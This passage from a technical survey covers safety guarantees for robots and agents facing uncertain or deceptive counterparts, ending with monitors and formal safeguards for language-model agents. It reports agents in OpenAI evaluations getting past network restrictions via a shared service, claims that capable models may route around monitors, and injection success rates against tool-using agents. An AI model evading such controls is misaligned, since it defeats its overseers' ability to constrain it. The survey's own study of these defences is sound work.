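The second step lets the method return to the full worst case when no role explains the driver's behaviour. The probability then moves to the lowest $\beta$, where all trajectories are almost equally likely, so the monitor drops hardly any of them and the tube grows back to nearly its full size. $\beta$ measures how far the robot should trust its model, as it does in Fisac and colleagues' drone.

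A simplified example with two options shows how this works. Suppose that at every step the driver either yields, which has value 1 in the model, or pushes on, which has value 0. The monitor starts with equal probabilities for the three values of $\beta$. The driver pushes on 47.5% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 26.9% of the time at $\beta=1$, and about twice in a billion steps at $\beta=20$. After the driver has yielded five times, the monitor assigns a probability of 80% to $\beta=20$ and 6% to the driver pushing on at the next step. After 18 yields, the probability of pushing on falls below 0.001 and the monitor drops "pushes on" from $U_H$.

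If the driver then pushes on, the monitor's probability for $\beta=20$ immediately drops almost to zero. The predicted probability that the driver will push on again is now 27%, so the option returns to $U_H$. One unexpected action is enough to restore the caution, but the robot has to stay safe during that action with the smaller tube.

### Results in simulation and on recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues simulated two traffic situations and three kinds of driver: one who followed the model, one who followed it with errors, and one who ignored the robot and kept the controls constant, like a distracted driver. Each row averages 20 interactions. The override rate measures how often the monitor took control from the planner:

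| Situation and driver | Override rate, full worst case | Override rate, adaptive | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout, with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Highway, with errors | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

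Neither monitor allowed a collision. As its designers intended, the adaptive monitor intervened much less than the full one with drivers who fitted the model, and about as often with distracted drivers. But each row covers only 20 interactions, so the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Two further tests each removed one part of the method. A monitor that inferred the driver's role but always trusted its model of the driver had a collision rate of 25% with the distracted driver in the roundabout. A monitor that tracked its confidence but assumed that drivers ignore the robot had no collisions, but it intervened about as often as the full worst-case monitor (24.7 compared with 23.3), even when the driver was cooperative. Modelling how drivers react to the robot therefore reduces interventions, and detecting when that model is wrong reduces collisions.

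Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the adaptive and full tubes with the smallest tube their approach could justify in hindsight, built from the controls the other driver actually used. The adaptive tube was much closer to this minimum than the full tube was, and it flagged far fewer encounters as unsafe. It still flagged some, and even the hindsight tube was more cautious than real drivers. Because the recorded cars don't react to the monitor, this test measures only how cautious the method is, not whether it prevents crashes.

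### An opponent that behaves until the critical moment

In the two-option example, a driver who yields 18 times and then pushes on meets a robot that has just stopped preparing for that move. An ordinary driver does this by accident, but a hostile driver, or a learned agent whose training rewarded exploiting the robot, could do it on purpose. A worst-case guarantee covers such opponents, but the adaptive monitor offers none against them, because its tube is correct only for the $U_H$ it has chosen and the other agent influences that choice.

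Tian and colleagues' method keeps the limits fixed while the monitor looks two seconds ahead. *Deception Game*, by Hu and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by also including the robot's future beliefs in the game, so the robot plans for an opponent that may behave ambiguously now to exploit the ambiguity later. In one simulated run, a person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, which kept both possibilities open. The car steered left, and the person's reaction showed that they were on foot. The car then passed safely in front of them, which would have been risky if they had been on a Segway.

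The guarantee depends on what the paper calls the inference hypothesis, which is that the opponent's next action always fits at least one type to which the robot currently assigns a probability of at least $\epsilon$. The hypothesis fails if a Segway rider moves at walking pace until the probability of "Segway" has dropped below $\epsilon$ and then accelerates. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero makes the robot prepare for the full worst case again.

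Hu and colleagues tested the policy with $\epsilon=0.2$ in a small version of the game that they could solve accurately. As long as the hypothesis held, the policy had no failures in 1,000 trials, and the car finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a policy that always prepared for both types. When opponents used actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05, the first policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the second still never failed.

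The larger version was too big to solve exactly, so the researchers trained both the policies and the adversarial opponents by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the car hit the person or left the road:

| Simulated person | Car prepares for the likeliest type | Car always prepares for every type | *Deception Game* policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, keeps to the hypothesis | 40.7% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
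| Hostile, violates the hypothesis | 62.5% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Heads for a goal, with random variation | 10.3% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The middle row shows that when opponents violate the hypothesis, the failure rate rises from 5.7% to 36.4%, more than four times that of the policy that prepares for everything. In exchange for its lower failure rate, that policy does not finish the crossing in about 84% of the trials. It still fails sometimes because its solution is approximate, since an exact worst-case policy would not fail from a state where safety is possible. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot offer a theoretical guarantee for policies trained this way.

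The hypothesis is easier to defend for facts about what a person can physically do than for facts about what they intend. A pedestrian can't reach the speed of a Segway, so evidence that someone is on foot limits what they can do next. A driver who intends to yield can still change their mind, so evidence of that intention doesn't limit what they can do.

### Faster predictions

Faster computation should help if the danger lies in the time between a surprise and the robot's reaction. Earlier systems that tracked confidence in this way had to move slowly and handled at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025) run the calculation on a graphics processor in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their program simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel, each with a goal and a value of $\beta$ drawn from the robot's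 current beliefs, instead of going through every position a person could reach.

A prediction for one person, ten steps ahead, takes 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor. The reported 300-fold speed-up compares this with plain Python on an ordinary processor, which takes 2.5 seconds. Compiled code on the ordinary processor takes 0.23 seconds, so the gain from the graphics processor itself is closer to 30-fold. When a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.4 m/s, the gap between them closes by about 6 m in 2.5 seconds and by 2 cm in 0.008 seconds.

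Lu and colleagues tested the system with a wheeled robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. With five people in the room, the system made 11 predictions a second, slightly more often than the robot replanned its route. In another test with two people, it made 45 a second while the robot moved at up to 1.1 m/s.

The tests still produced near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model predicted. People often adjusted their path to the robot's, which the model doesn't cover. The method also offers no worst-case guarantee, because the planner treats a position as blocked only if the predicted probability of a collision there is at least 10%. Lu and colleagues propose adding reachability analysis to obtain stronger guarantees.

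The robot also froze at first, because with several people in the room the predictions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by making fast movements practically impossible in the model for anyone the camera saw standing still. The robot could then pass, but the predictions no longer include a person who stands still and then steps quickly into its path.

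## Can one strategy keep a worst-case guarantee and still do well in ordinary cases?

The adaptive monitors gained speed by dropping unlikely behaviours from $B$, which leaves the robot unprotected when one of them occurs. The designer can use the same kind of prediction with less risk by keeping every possible behaviour in $B$, looking for every strategy that withstands them all, and using the predictions only to choose among those strategies. A wrong prediction then makes the system slower, but the guarantee still holds.

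### A hard limit and a good average

Suppose the system has to make two trips and picks a route each time. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B takes 6 minutes if the other agent gives way and 20 if it doesn't. Past trips suggest that the other agent gives way 90% of the time, independently on each trip. The total must never exceed 30 minutes.

Route B averages $0.9\cdot 6+0.1\cdot 20=7.4$ minutes, so the system would like to use it as often as it can afford to:

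| Plan | Average total | Longest total |
|---|---|---|
| A twice | 20 | 20 |
| A, then B | 17.4 | 30 |
| B, then B again only if the first trip went well | 15.06 | 30 |
| B twice | 14.8 | 40 |

Taking B twice is fastest on average, but it breaks the limit if the other agent refuses to give way on both trips. The third plan averages $7.4+0.9\cdot 7.4+0.1\cdot 10=15.06$ minutes. If its first trip takes 20 minutes, the system has exactly the 10 minutes left that route A needs. Keeping the limit therefore adds only 0.26 minutes on average.

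Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call the general problem beyond-worst-case synthesis. The designer supplies a limit $W$, a target average $E$ and a random strategy $\hat\tau$ that models the other agent's ordinary behaviour. The task is to find a strategy $\sigma$ with

$$\forall \tau:\ \text{cost}(\sigma,\tau)\le W \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(\sigma,\hat\tau)\big]\le E.$$

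The best plan is the strategy that meets both conditions with the lowest possible $E$. The model $\hat\tau$ can give probability zero to moves that only a hostile agent would make, because the first condition already covers them.

For the two trips, the safety algorithm can rule out unsafe moves once each state includes the time already spent. After a first trip of 20 minutes, route B could bring the total to 40, so the algorithm forbids B there. It allows B at the start because the system can still keep the guarantee by taking route A on the second trip. The system then picks the permitted moves with the best average.

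If the other agent gives way only half the time, the third plan averages 24.5 minutes, which is worse than taking A twice, but it never takes more than 30. It beats taking A twice whenever the other agent gives way more than 5 times in 7. The plan gets its good average by accepting a weaker guarantee, since a hostile agent can make it take 30 minutes every time, when the system could have guaranteed 20.

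How much the average improves depends heavily on the exact limit. With a limit of 29 minutes, the only strategy left is to take A twice, and the average rises from 15.06 to 20 minutes. Brenguier and colleagues call such strategies "strongly risk averse" because they rule out any outcome beyond the limit, however improbable. That is right for a hard limit, but if a 30-minute total would merely be annoying, the designer should account for it in the average instead.

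### Keeping enough in reserve

The 2013 paper uses the example of a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. The car averages 33 minutes but takes 71 in heavy traffic, which happens 10% of the time. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The station is 2 minutes from home, and the train takes 35 minutes once it leaves, but each time the commuter checks, there is a 10% chance that it is delayed another 3 minutes.

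The best plan is to go to the station, wait out up to three delays, and then go home and cycle. It averages about 37 minutes and never takes more than $2+9+2+45=58$ minutes. Waiting out a fourth delay would bring the worst case to 61, so the commuter has to count the delays. Such strategies therefore need memory, even though the best worst-case strategy and the best average strategy for this kind of problem can each depend on the current state alone.

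Reserves work differently when the system cares about its average payoff over an infinite play. In a game that Brenguier and colleagues use, the system can earn 1 per step by staying put. It can also make a three-step round trip that earns 6, but at the last step the other agent may send it back a step without paying it anything. If the agent lets it complete the trip 90% of the time, always travelling earns about 1.86 per step on average, but if the agent never lets it through, always travelling earns 0.

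Under the combined strategy, the system travels for a long stretch and then checks its average payoff. If the average fell below the guaranteed level, the system stays put long enough to make up the shortfall, then starts travelling again. With suitable lengths for the two phases, it can guarantee any level below 1 and still average as close to 1.86 as the designer likes. Over a long enough play, any finite loss has a negligible effect on the average. Later payoffs can't make up for a collision, however, so the combination suits costs and delays but not safety properties, which require the system to avoid the bad event altogether.

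Requiring both conditions can make the computation harder. For problems like the commuter's, either condition alone can be handled in polynomial time, but the combination is NP-hard, and the known algorithm's running time grows with the time limit. For long-run averages, the combination is in the same complexity class as the worst-case problem alone. Brenguier and colleagues also report a polynomial-time version in which the threshold must hold only with probability one under the model. That version no longer protects against behaviour the model leaves out, the protection the worst-case condition was meant to provide.

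### Regret: doing without probabilities

A designer who has no trustworthy figure like 90% can minimize regret instead, like the robot arm that stayed near the human. As a formula, the most that hindsight could have saved is

$$\text{Reg}(\sigma)=\max_{\tau}\Big(\text{cost}(\sigma,\tau)-\min_{\sigma'}\text{cost}(\sigma',\tau)\Big).$$

Taking A on both trips has a regret of 8 minutes, because it takes 20 minutes and the other agent might have given way both times, in which case the trips could have taken 12. The plan that starts with B has a regret of 14 minutes. If the other agent refuses on the first trip but would have given way on the second, that plan takes 30 minutes, while A followed by B would have taken 16. Taking A twice has the smallest regret of all the plans.

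Minimizing regret can also favour gambling. In a lottery example that Jean-François Raskin used in a 2015 talk, playing gains 8 euros if the numbers win and loses 2 if they don't. Not playing has the best worst case, 0 euros, but a regret of 8 if the numbers would have won. Playing has a regret of at most 2, so a player who minimizes regret plays whatever the odds. That player loses money on average if the chance of winning is below 20%.

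So regret is neither a cautious rule nor a bold one, and it can recommend poor choices when it ignores available probabilities. It makes more sense when the system faces one of several fixed environments and doesn't know which. In the round-trip game, if the other agent always makes the same choice, the system can travel once and then settle on whichever option pays more, with no regret in the long run. But if the agent lets it through once and then blocks it forever, the system keeps trying and earns 0, although staying put would have guaranteed 1. Assuming fixed opponents shrinks $B$ again, and it doesn't necessarily make the computation easier. For agents that fix their whole sequence of moves in advance, no algorithm can decide in general whether some strategy keeps the long-run average's regret below a given threshold.

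### Exploiting weak opponents safely

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, but it doesn't actively exploit weak players, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*. A poker system can exploit them by building a model of its opponent during play and choosing the best reply to that model, but it can lose badly if the model is wrong.

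Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. The system can guarantee the game's value, an average of 0 per round, by playing each option a third of the time. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the others a quarter each, always playing paper wins 0.25 per round on average. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win 1 per round. The system could instead play paper in a fraction $p$ of the rounds and choose equally among the three options in the rest. This wins $0.25p$ per round on average against the rock-heavy opponent and never loses more than $p$ per round on average against any opponent. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call strategies with such a bound ε-safe, and propose a way to vary the allowed loss $\varepsilon$ during play.

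*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies how much a system can risk, given a model of the opponent and the history of the match. In some games, an opponent can make mistakes that lower its payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The system can then risk the amount those mistakes have already won it on average and still earn at least the value of the game overall. This is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, because playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against every opponent.

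The usual way to compute a limited exploit is to assume that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can against the system. Ganzfried notes that the result is also the best reply to the model among all strategies whose possible loss stays below some bound. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, choose $p$ during play:

1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation. Treat a departure from equilibrium as real only if a confidence interval that allows for repeated checking lies clearly to one side of the equilibrium frequency.
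2. Build a model that differs from equilibrium only by the smallest departures the data support.
3. Compute replies for several values of $p$.
4. Before playing a reply, compute the most that any opponent could win against it. Discard it if the figure exceeds a fixed budget.

Li and Huang tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. They used 24 flawed opponents, with ten runs of 800 hands against each:

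| Strategy | Average gain per hand near the end of a run | Most any opponent could win per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | Practically 0 |
| Equilibrium half the time, best reply to the model half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Best reply to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The half-and-half mixture earned slightly more, but it risked almost 14 times the budget. Even against a nearly perfect opponent, the best reply is an extreme strategy, and playing it half the time keeps half of its weakness.

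The method passed its hardest test, which was against opponents that changed their behaviour to trap it. One opponent played badly until the system began to exploit it, then switched to the best reply. The system lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget. The robots that inferred what type of person they faced were vulnerable to this trick because their guarantee depended on the inference. This method's fourth step doesn't use the model, so a misleading opponent can reduce the system's gain but can't push its expected loss beyond the budget.

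The drawback is that the system earned less than a fifth of what was available. Small, widespread mistakes take a long time to confirm. It takes roughly a thousand observations of a situation to detect that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%. The system exploited one of twelve opponents with such mistakes within 800 hands, and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it gained nothing from three opponents whose mistakes were worth about 1.3 chips per hand, because the situations where they made them came up too rarely.

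The fourth step also needs a game small enough to search completely. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) address large poker games, where players have only approximate equilibrium strategies, by replacing the value of the game with the worst payoff the approximate strategy could get. This gives a weaker but still usable guarantee. All these guarantees concern average winnings, so any single hand can still go badly. That is acceptable in poker, but in traffic a limit of 0.001 expected collisions per encounter would still permit collisions.

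### When no strategy can guarantee success

Every method so far improves on a guarantee that the system can already give. If the limit for the two trips is 19 minutes, no plan meets it in the worst case, so these methods have no guaranteed plans to choose from. The system still has to act, and a plan that might meet the limit is better than one that can't.

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, look for a strategy that never needlessly gives up a chance of success. They work with goals in LTLf, the version of LTL for plays that end. After any history, a strategy can succeed against every behaviour of the other agent, against some, or against none. It is a best-effort strategy if, after every history it can produce, no other strategy would do better on this three-level scale. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic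 Domains* (2025), the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones where winning strategies exist. If the other agent's cooperation makes the goal enforceable along the way, a best-effort strategy enforces it from then on.

Such a strategy always exists. The proof in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) starts from any strategy, finds a history after which that strategy does worse than it could, replaces its behavior from that point on with something better, and repeats. The resulting sequence of strategies converges to one that can't be improved in this way. Computing such a strategy takes doubly exponential time in the length of the goal, as ordinary synthesis does.

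For goals that the system either achieves or doesn't, the best-effort strategies are the admissible ones, meaning those that no other strategy weakly dominates. The assume-admissible rule uses admissibility to restrict what other agents might do, but here admissibility restricts only the system's own choice, so $B$ still contains everything.

### Robots that keep trying

When actions have costs, an admissible strategy can give up guaranteed success. Muvvala and colleagues give a game in which the system can guarantee reaching its goal at a cost of 10, or take a route that costs 1 if the other agent cooperates but may never reach the goal if it doesn't. The riskier route is admissible because no other strategy does as well when the other agent cooperates. On the two trips, all six possible plans are admissible, so admissibility doesn't help choose among them.

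They therefore propose admissible winning strategies, which are admissible strategies that never give up the ability to force success once they have it. These also always exist. In one of their grid worlds, the system starts where it can guarantee reaching its goal. A plain admissible strategy may step west, out of the region where success is guaranteed, because that path might be shorter. The admissible winning strategy goes north, which keeps the guarantee, and still takes a shortcut later if the other agent stays out of the way. A best-effort strategy also keeps the guarantee, but the best-effort standard rates the shortcut and the longer route equally because both succeed.

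A similar difference appears with the robot arm that builds an arch while a person may undo its work. The arch can have a box or a cylinder on top, and moving the cylinder uses twice as much energy. Best-effort strategies may use either, but the admissible strategies that first optimize the worst case, and then the result if the person cooperates, always use the box.

Muvvala and Lahijanian add a ranking for situations in which the system can't guarantee success. The system should first look for a safe admissible strategy, which has some chance of succeeding and never enters a state where success is impossible. If we carry this definition over to simultaneous moves, waiting in CROSSING until the other vehicle has gone qualifies. Driving out at step 1 doesn't, because it could lead to a crash. Admissibility alone doesn't rank either strategy above the other.

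If there is no safe admissible strategy, the system plays hopefully, assuming that the other agent will not force it into a state where success is impossible and preparing for the worst of the remaining behaviours. Unlike the other concepts here, this one makes an assumption about the other agent, and a hostile agent would violate it at once.

In their main experiment, a robot arm has to dry one object and then arrange it with another, while a person can move objects within two regions. One spot in the second region is out of the robot's reach, so the person could end the task by moving the object there. At first the robot has only hopeful strategies, and it picks up the object. Once it is holding the object, it has a safe admissible strategy, which is to put the object down in the first region, where the person can't move it out of reach, and wait for a chance to finish. The hopeful strategies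 also include a worse opening, in which the robot goes to another object and relies on the person to move the first one to a useful place. The game had about 22,500 states, and each stage of the computation took at most 25 seconds.

In tic-tac-toe, when only a win met the goal and the opponent moved first, nearly every move counted as hopeful, so the strategy gave little guidance. When a draw also met the goal, the system chose moves that guaranteed at least a draw while giving the opponent chances to make mistakes. These experiments show the behaviour the definitions produce, but they don't measure how often a robot finishes its task around real people, which depends on how those people behave.

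None of these strategies makes an unrealizable specification realizable. A vehicle that waits at the crossing is doing its best, and it may still wait forever. The designer can, however, separate the parts of the specification that the system can guarantee from those it can only try for. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) automates this kind of choice for several objectives that the system can't guarantee together. One version maximizes what the system can guarantee, and two others also let it take advantage of how the environment has behaved so far. In CROSSING, the vehicle would guarantee that it never collides, and cross once the other vehicle has gone.

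## What do designers of safeguards for language-model agents assume?

A designer who can't guarantee a whole specification can still separate the parts the system can enforce from the parts it can only attempt. This is harder for a language-model agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment services. The designer has to account for both the people and programs the agent deals with and the language model itself, whose next action nobody can derive from its code. Proposed safeguards differ mainly in how much they assume about the model and about those people and programs.

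### Proofs that allow for many kinds of people

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want safety standards for powerful AI systems to be at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. They argue that testing alone cannot meet such standards, because an adversary may find a failure that the testers missed and because people may change their behaviour in response to the system. Drivers, for instance, might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The guarantees they propose have three components:

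- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, and they note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of a single prediction. The proof must then cover every combination of behaviours in these sets, which is the condition $\forall \tau \in B$.

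Choosing the size of the sets therefore again means choosing between worst-case and rational opponents. Suppose an assistant must pay every genuine invoice that arrives by email and never pay a forged one. If the set for each sender contains every message that person could send, it includes a forgery that looks exactly like a genuine invoice, so no strategy meets the specification. If the set contains only what suppliers would send when fraud costs them more than it earns, every invoice is genuine, and the assistant meets the specification by paying them all. The proof of this is valid, but it doesn't cover a thief who has no contract to lose.

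Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. The top level of their 0-to-5 scale of world models has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. But they accept that such rigour is out of reach for social behaviour, and they allow a designer to combine, for example, a strict model of the sensors with a less strict model of the people. In their self-driving example, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving. If they don't, a backup system that assumes less takes over and maintains a smaller set of safety rules.

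Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models against the possible objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit, and that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second argument is weaker for models of people than for models of machinery, because an AI may predict people with a model that no human can check. Errors also accumulate, so if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the guarantee holds over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

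### Treating the language model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several American universities, makes the most cautious assumption about the language model. The model may make mistakes, follow a stranger's instructions or pursue aims of its own, and the security argument must still hold. The paper compares the model to a program running on an operating system, which confines programs whether or not they are malicious. The model proposes actions, and a separate component called a reference monitor allows or rejects each one according to an explicit policy.

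In the formula for a guarantee, $\sigma$ is now the monitor's rule, and $\tau$ covers the model's proposals and everything outsiders send the model. These proposals and inputs can be anything, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether the model is rational or whether its goals depend on the wording of its instructions. But the guarantee covers only prohibited actions, so a monitor that blocks every step of a task satisfies it.

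The guarantee also requires every action that matters to pass through the monitor. Critics object that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around it. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations once got past their network restrictions because a shared service could make outside requests on their behalf. The paper attributes this to gaps in how OpenAI had applied the security principles, so the incident doesn't show that containment can't work. But more capable agents are also better at finding actions the designer didn't model.

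*Tether* (2026) narrows this gap by checking the side effects of an agent's commands, including network connections that a script opens. Designers write its rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so they can prove general facts about a policy, for example that an agent can never use the network after reading a sensitive file.

Somebody also has to write the policy, and a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context. If a second language model decides what counts as sensitive, nobody can prove what the monitor will do. Automatic translation of written rules into formal ones isn't reliable yet either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

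### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It must never transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.
- It must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient.

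The monitor can enforce the transfer limit by keeping a running total for each recipient and day, and the revocation rule by recording that the user has revoked access. Both checks work whatever the model proposes. The third rule requires judging whether a message contains personal information, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

Ray studies monitors that decide before each irreversible action whether to allow it, never let a violation through, and never interfere with an agent that is obeying the rules. He proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can recognize which histories are still acceptable. The monitor therefore can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor can't know whether a confirmation will follow, so allowing the payment risks a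 violation and blocking it risks interfering with an agent that would have confirmed.

For rules that need a judge, there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking acceptable actions, and extra software that uses the same information can't improve on it. A designer can use ordinary examples to estimate how often the judge misses violations, but Ray notes that this estimate doesn't carry over to an adversary who can change the text the judge sees.

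### Accepting a failure rate

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can cover everything safety requires, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot directed by a language model to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. One layer of checks compares the plan with the instructions and the house rules before the robot moves. Another checks whether current conditions allow the robot to act, and cancels the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident enters the corridor.

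Each layer relies on the one before it, much as shielded agents rely on one another's promises, but it keeps its own promise only with a certain probability. If these probabilities are $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\geq\; p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

If each of the three layers works on 99% of plans, at least 97% of plans are safe, even if the layers' failures are not independent. Failures that occur together are dangerous for a safeguard that relies on a majority of agents, but they help here because a single failure is enough to make a plan unsafe. If all three layers always failed on the same plans, 99% of plans would be safe.

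Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where they are available, but consider them the wrong goal for a whole system built around a language model, because such a system may answer the same instruction differently each time and has to rely on imperfect sensors. Designers who treat the model as an untrusted component avoid this difficulty by guaranteeing less. They can guarantee that no forbidden tool runs, whatever the model outputs, but not that the plan does what the caregiver meant.

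Estimating the failure rates is harder than combining them. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so statistical methods that assume independent samples don't apply. The estimates also stop being valid when a developer replaces the model. They describe a particular mix of situations, and an opponent who can choose the situations may change that mix.

### What caution costs

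All this checking might leave an agent that is safe but useless. Dantas and colleagues review a study of tool-using agents in which safeguards stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks without a violation. They call this the most consequential single-study finding in their review, but rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low" because nobody has replicated it. They interpret it as evidence that agents whose actions are blocked look for other unsafe routes.

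The figure comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested two fairly small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. In the safeguarded version, the same language model also checked each proposed action against the rules, and could reject it up to three times before the system let it through. The 94% refers to one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, in the retail tests. The results without the checker make the low success rate look quite different:

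| Model and tests | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Blocking can't have caused the low rate of safe completion, because the rate was just as low or lower without it. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the retail row for GPT-OSS-20B, where nearly every completed task still contained a violation. Most of these violations were made-up customer or order identifiers. A checker that only reads text can't easily determine whether an identifier came from the database, so it probably missed many of them. The rule that let a fourth attempt through mattered little, since the checker rejected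 three proposals in a row in only 28 runs. The versions with a checker did require more computing, using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

Two papers from November 2026 tested monitors that apply formal rules instead of asking a language model. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor in Lean and proved that it allows an action only if the policy permits it. The monitor rejects an action if information is missing, and it accepts a customer's confirmation only once and only for the exact action the customer saw. They tested it with five Qwen models, the largest about the size of GPT-OSS-20B, on a newer version of the customer service tests.

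Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed records, in about 2% of runs, and with it they carried out none. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor and 68.9% with it. When the monitor also told the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Agents later carried out only 9.1% of the rejected actions by meeting the missing requirement, which suggests that most weren't essential to the task.

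The same monitor reduced success on ordinary tasks far more under a stricter policy, which let agents read a customer's own records and public data but never change anything. In this second set of tests, attempts to make the agents misuse their tools through direct instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%. The reduction therefore depended on how many useful actions the policy prohibited, much as how restrictive a shield is depends on its specification.

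A monitor can also make an agent more successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports cases where blocking a forbidden action prevented an unnoticed change to the records that would have made the task impossible to finish. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, go further and check the agent's whole plan before it uses any tool. The language model writes the plan in a restricted programming language, and an automated verifier checks that every path through it follows the rules and that it can't get stuck. If verification fails, the model revises the plan up to eight times. A monitor still checks every action, and if it blocks one, the plan shows the agent what it can do instead. The results for the strongest of their four models, Claude Opus 4.6, were:

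| Tests | Completed, no safeguards | Completed within the rules, no safeguards | Completed with SOTERIA, always within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Across all 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues found no violations. This result is limited evidence, because they measured violations by the same rules that the monitor enforced, and they corrected or added some of those rules while checking the results. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence, but in the last row, the safeguards reduced the number of completed tasks if we also count those that broke the rules. Verifying plans in advance was not enough without the monitor, since two smaller models still committed 12 and 22 violations in the airline tests. The customer service tests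 also cost roughly two to seven times as much per task, because the model wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

Verified plans also help with some of the rules that Ray's monitors cannot enforce, such as one requiring an agent that writes a file to read it back later. The verifier checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and the system looks for unmet obligations when the task ends. Because the task has an end, the agent must read the file before finishing, and it violates the rule at a definite moment if it finishes without doing so. But an agent that never finishes may still never read the file.

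### What depends on the other agents

These rules concern what one agent does with its own tools. When several agents have to achieve something together, a monitor around one of them can secure only that agent's part:

| Goal | What the monitor can ensure | What depends on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safe use of tools | The agent runs only permitted tools, with permitted arguments | Nothing, if the monitor's records are accurate |
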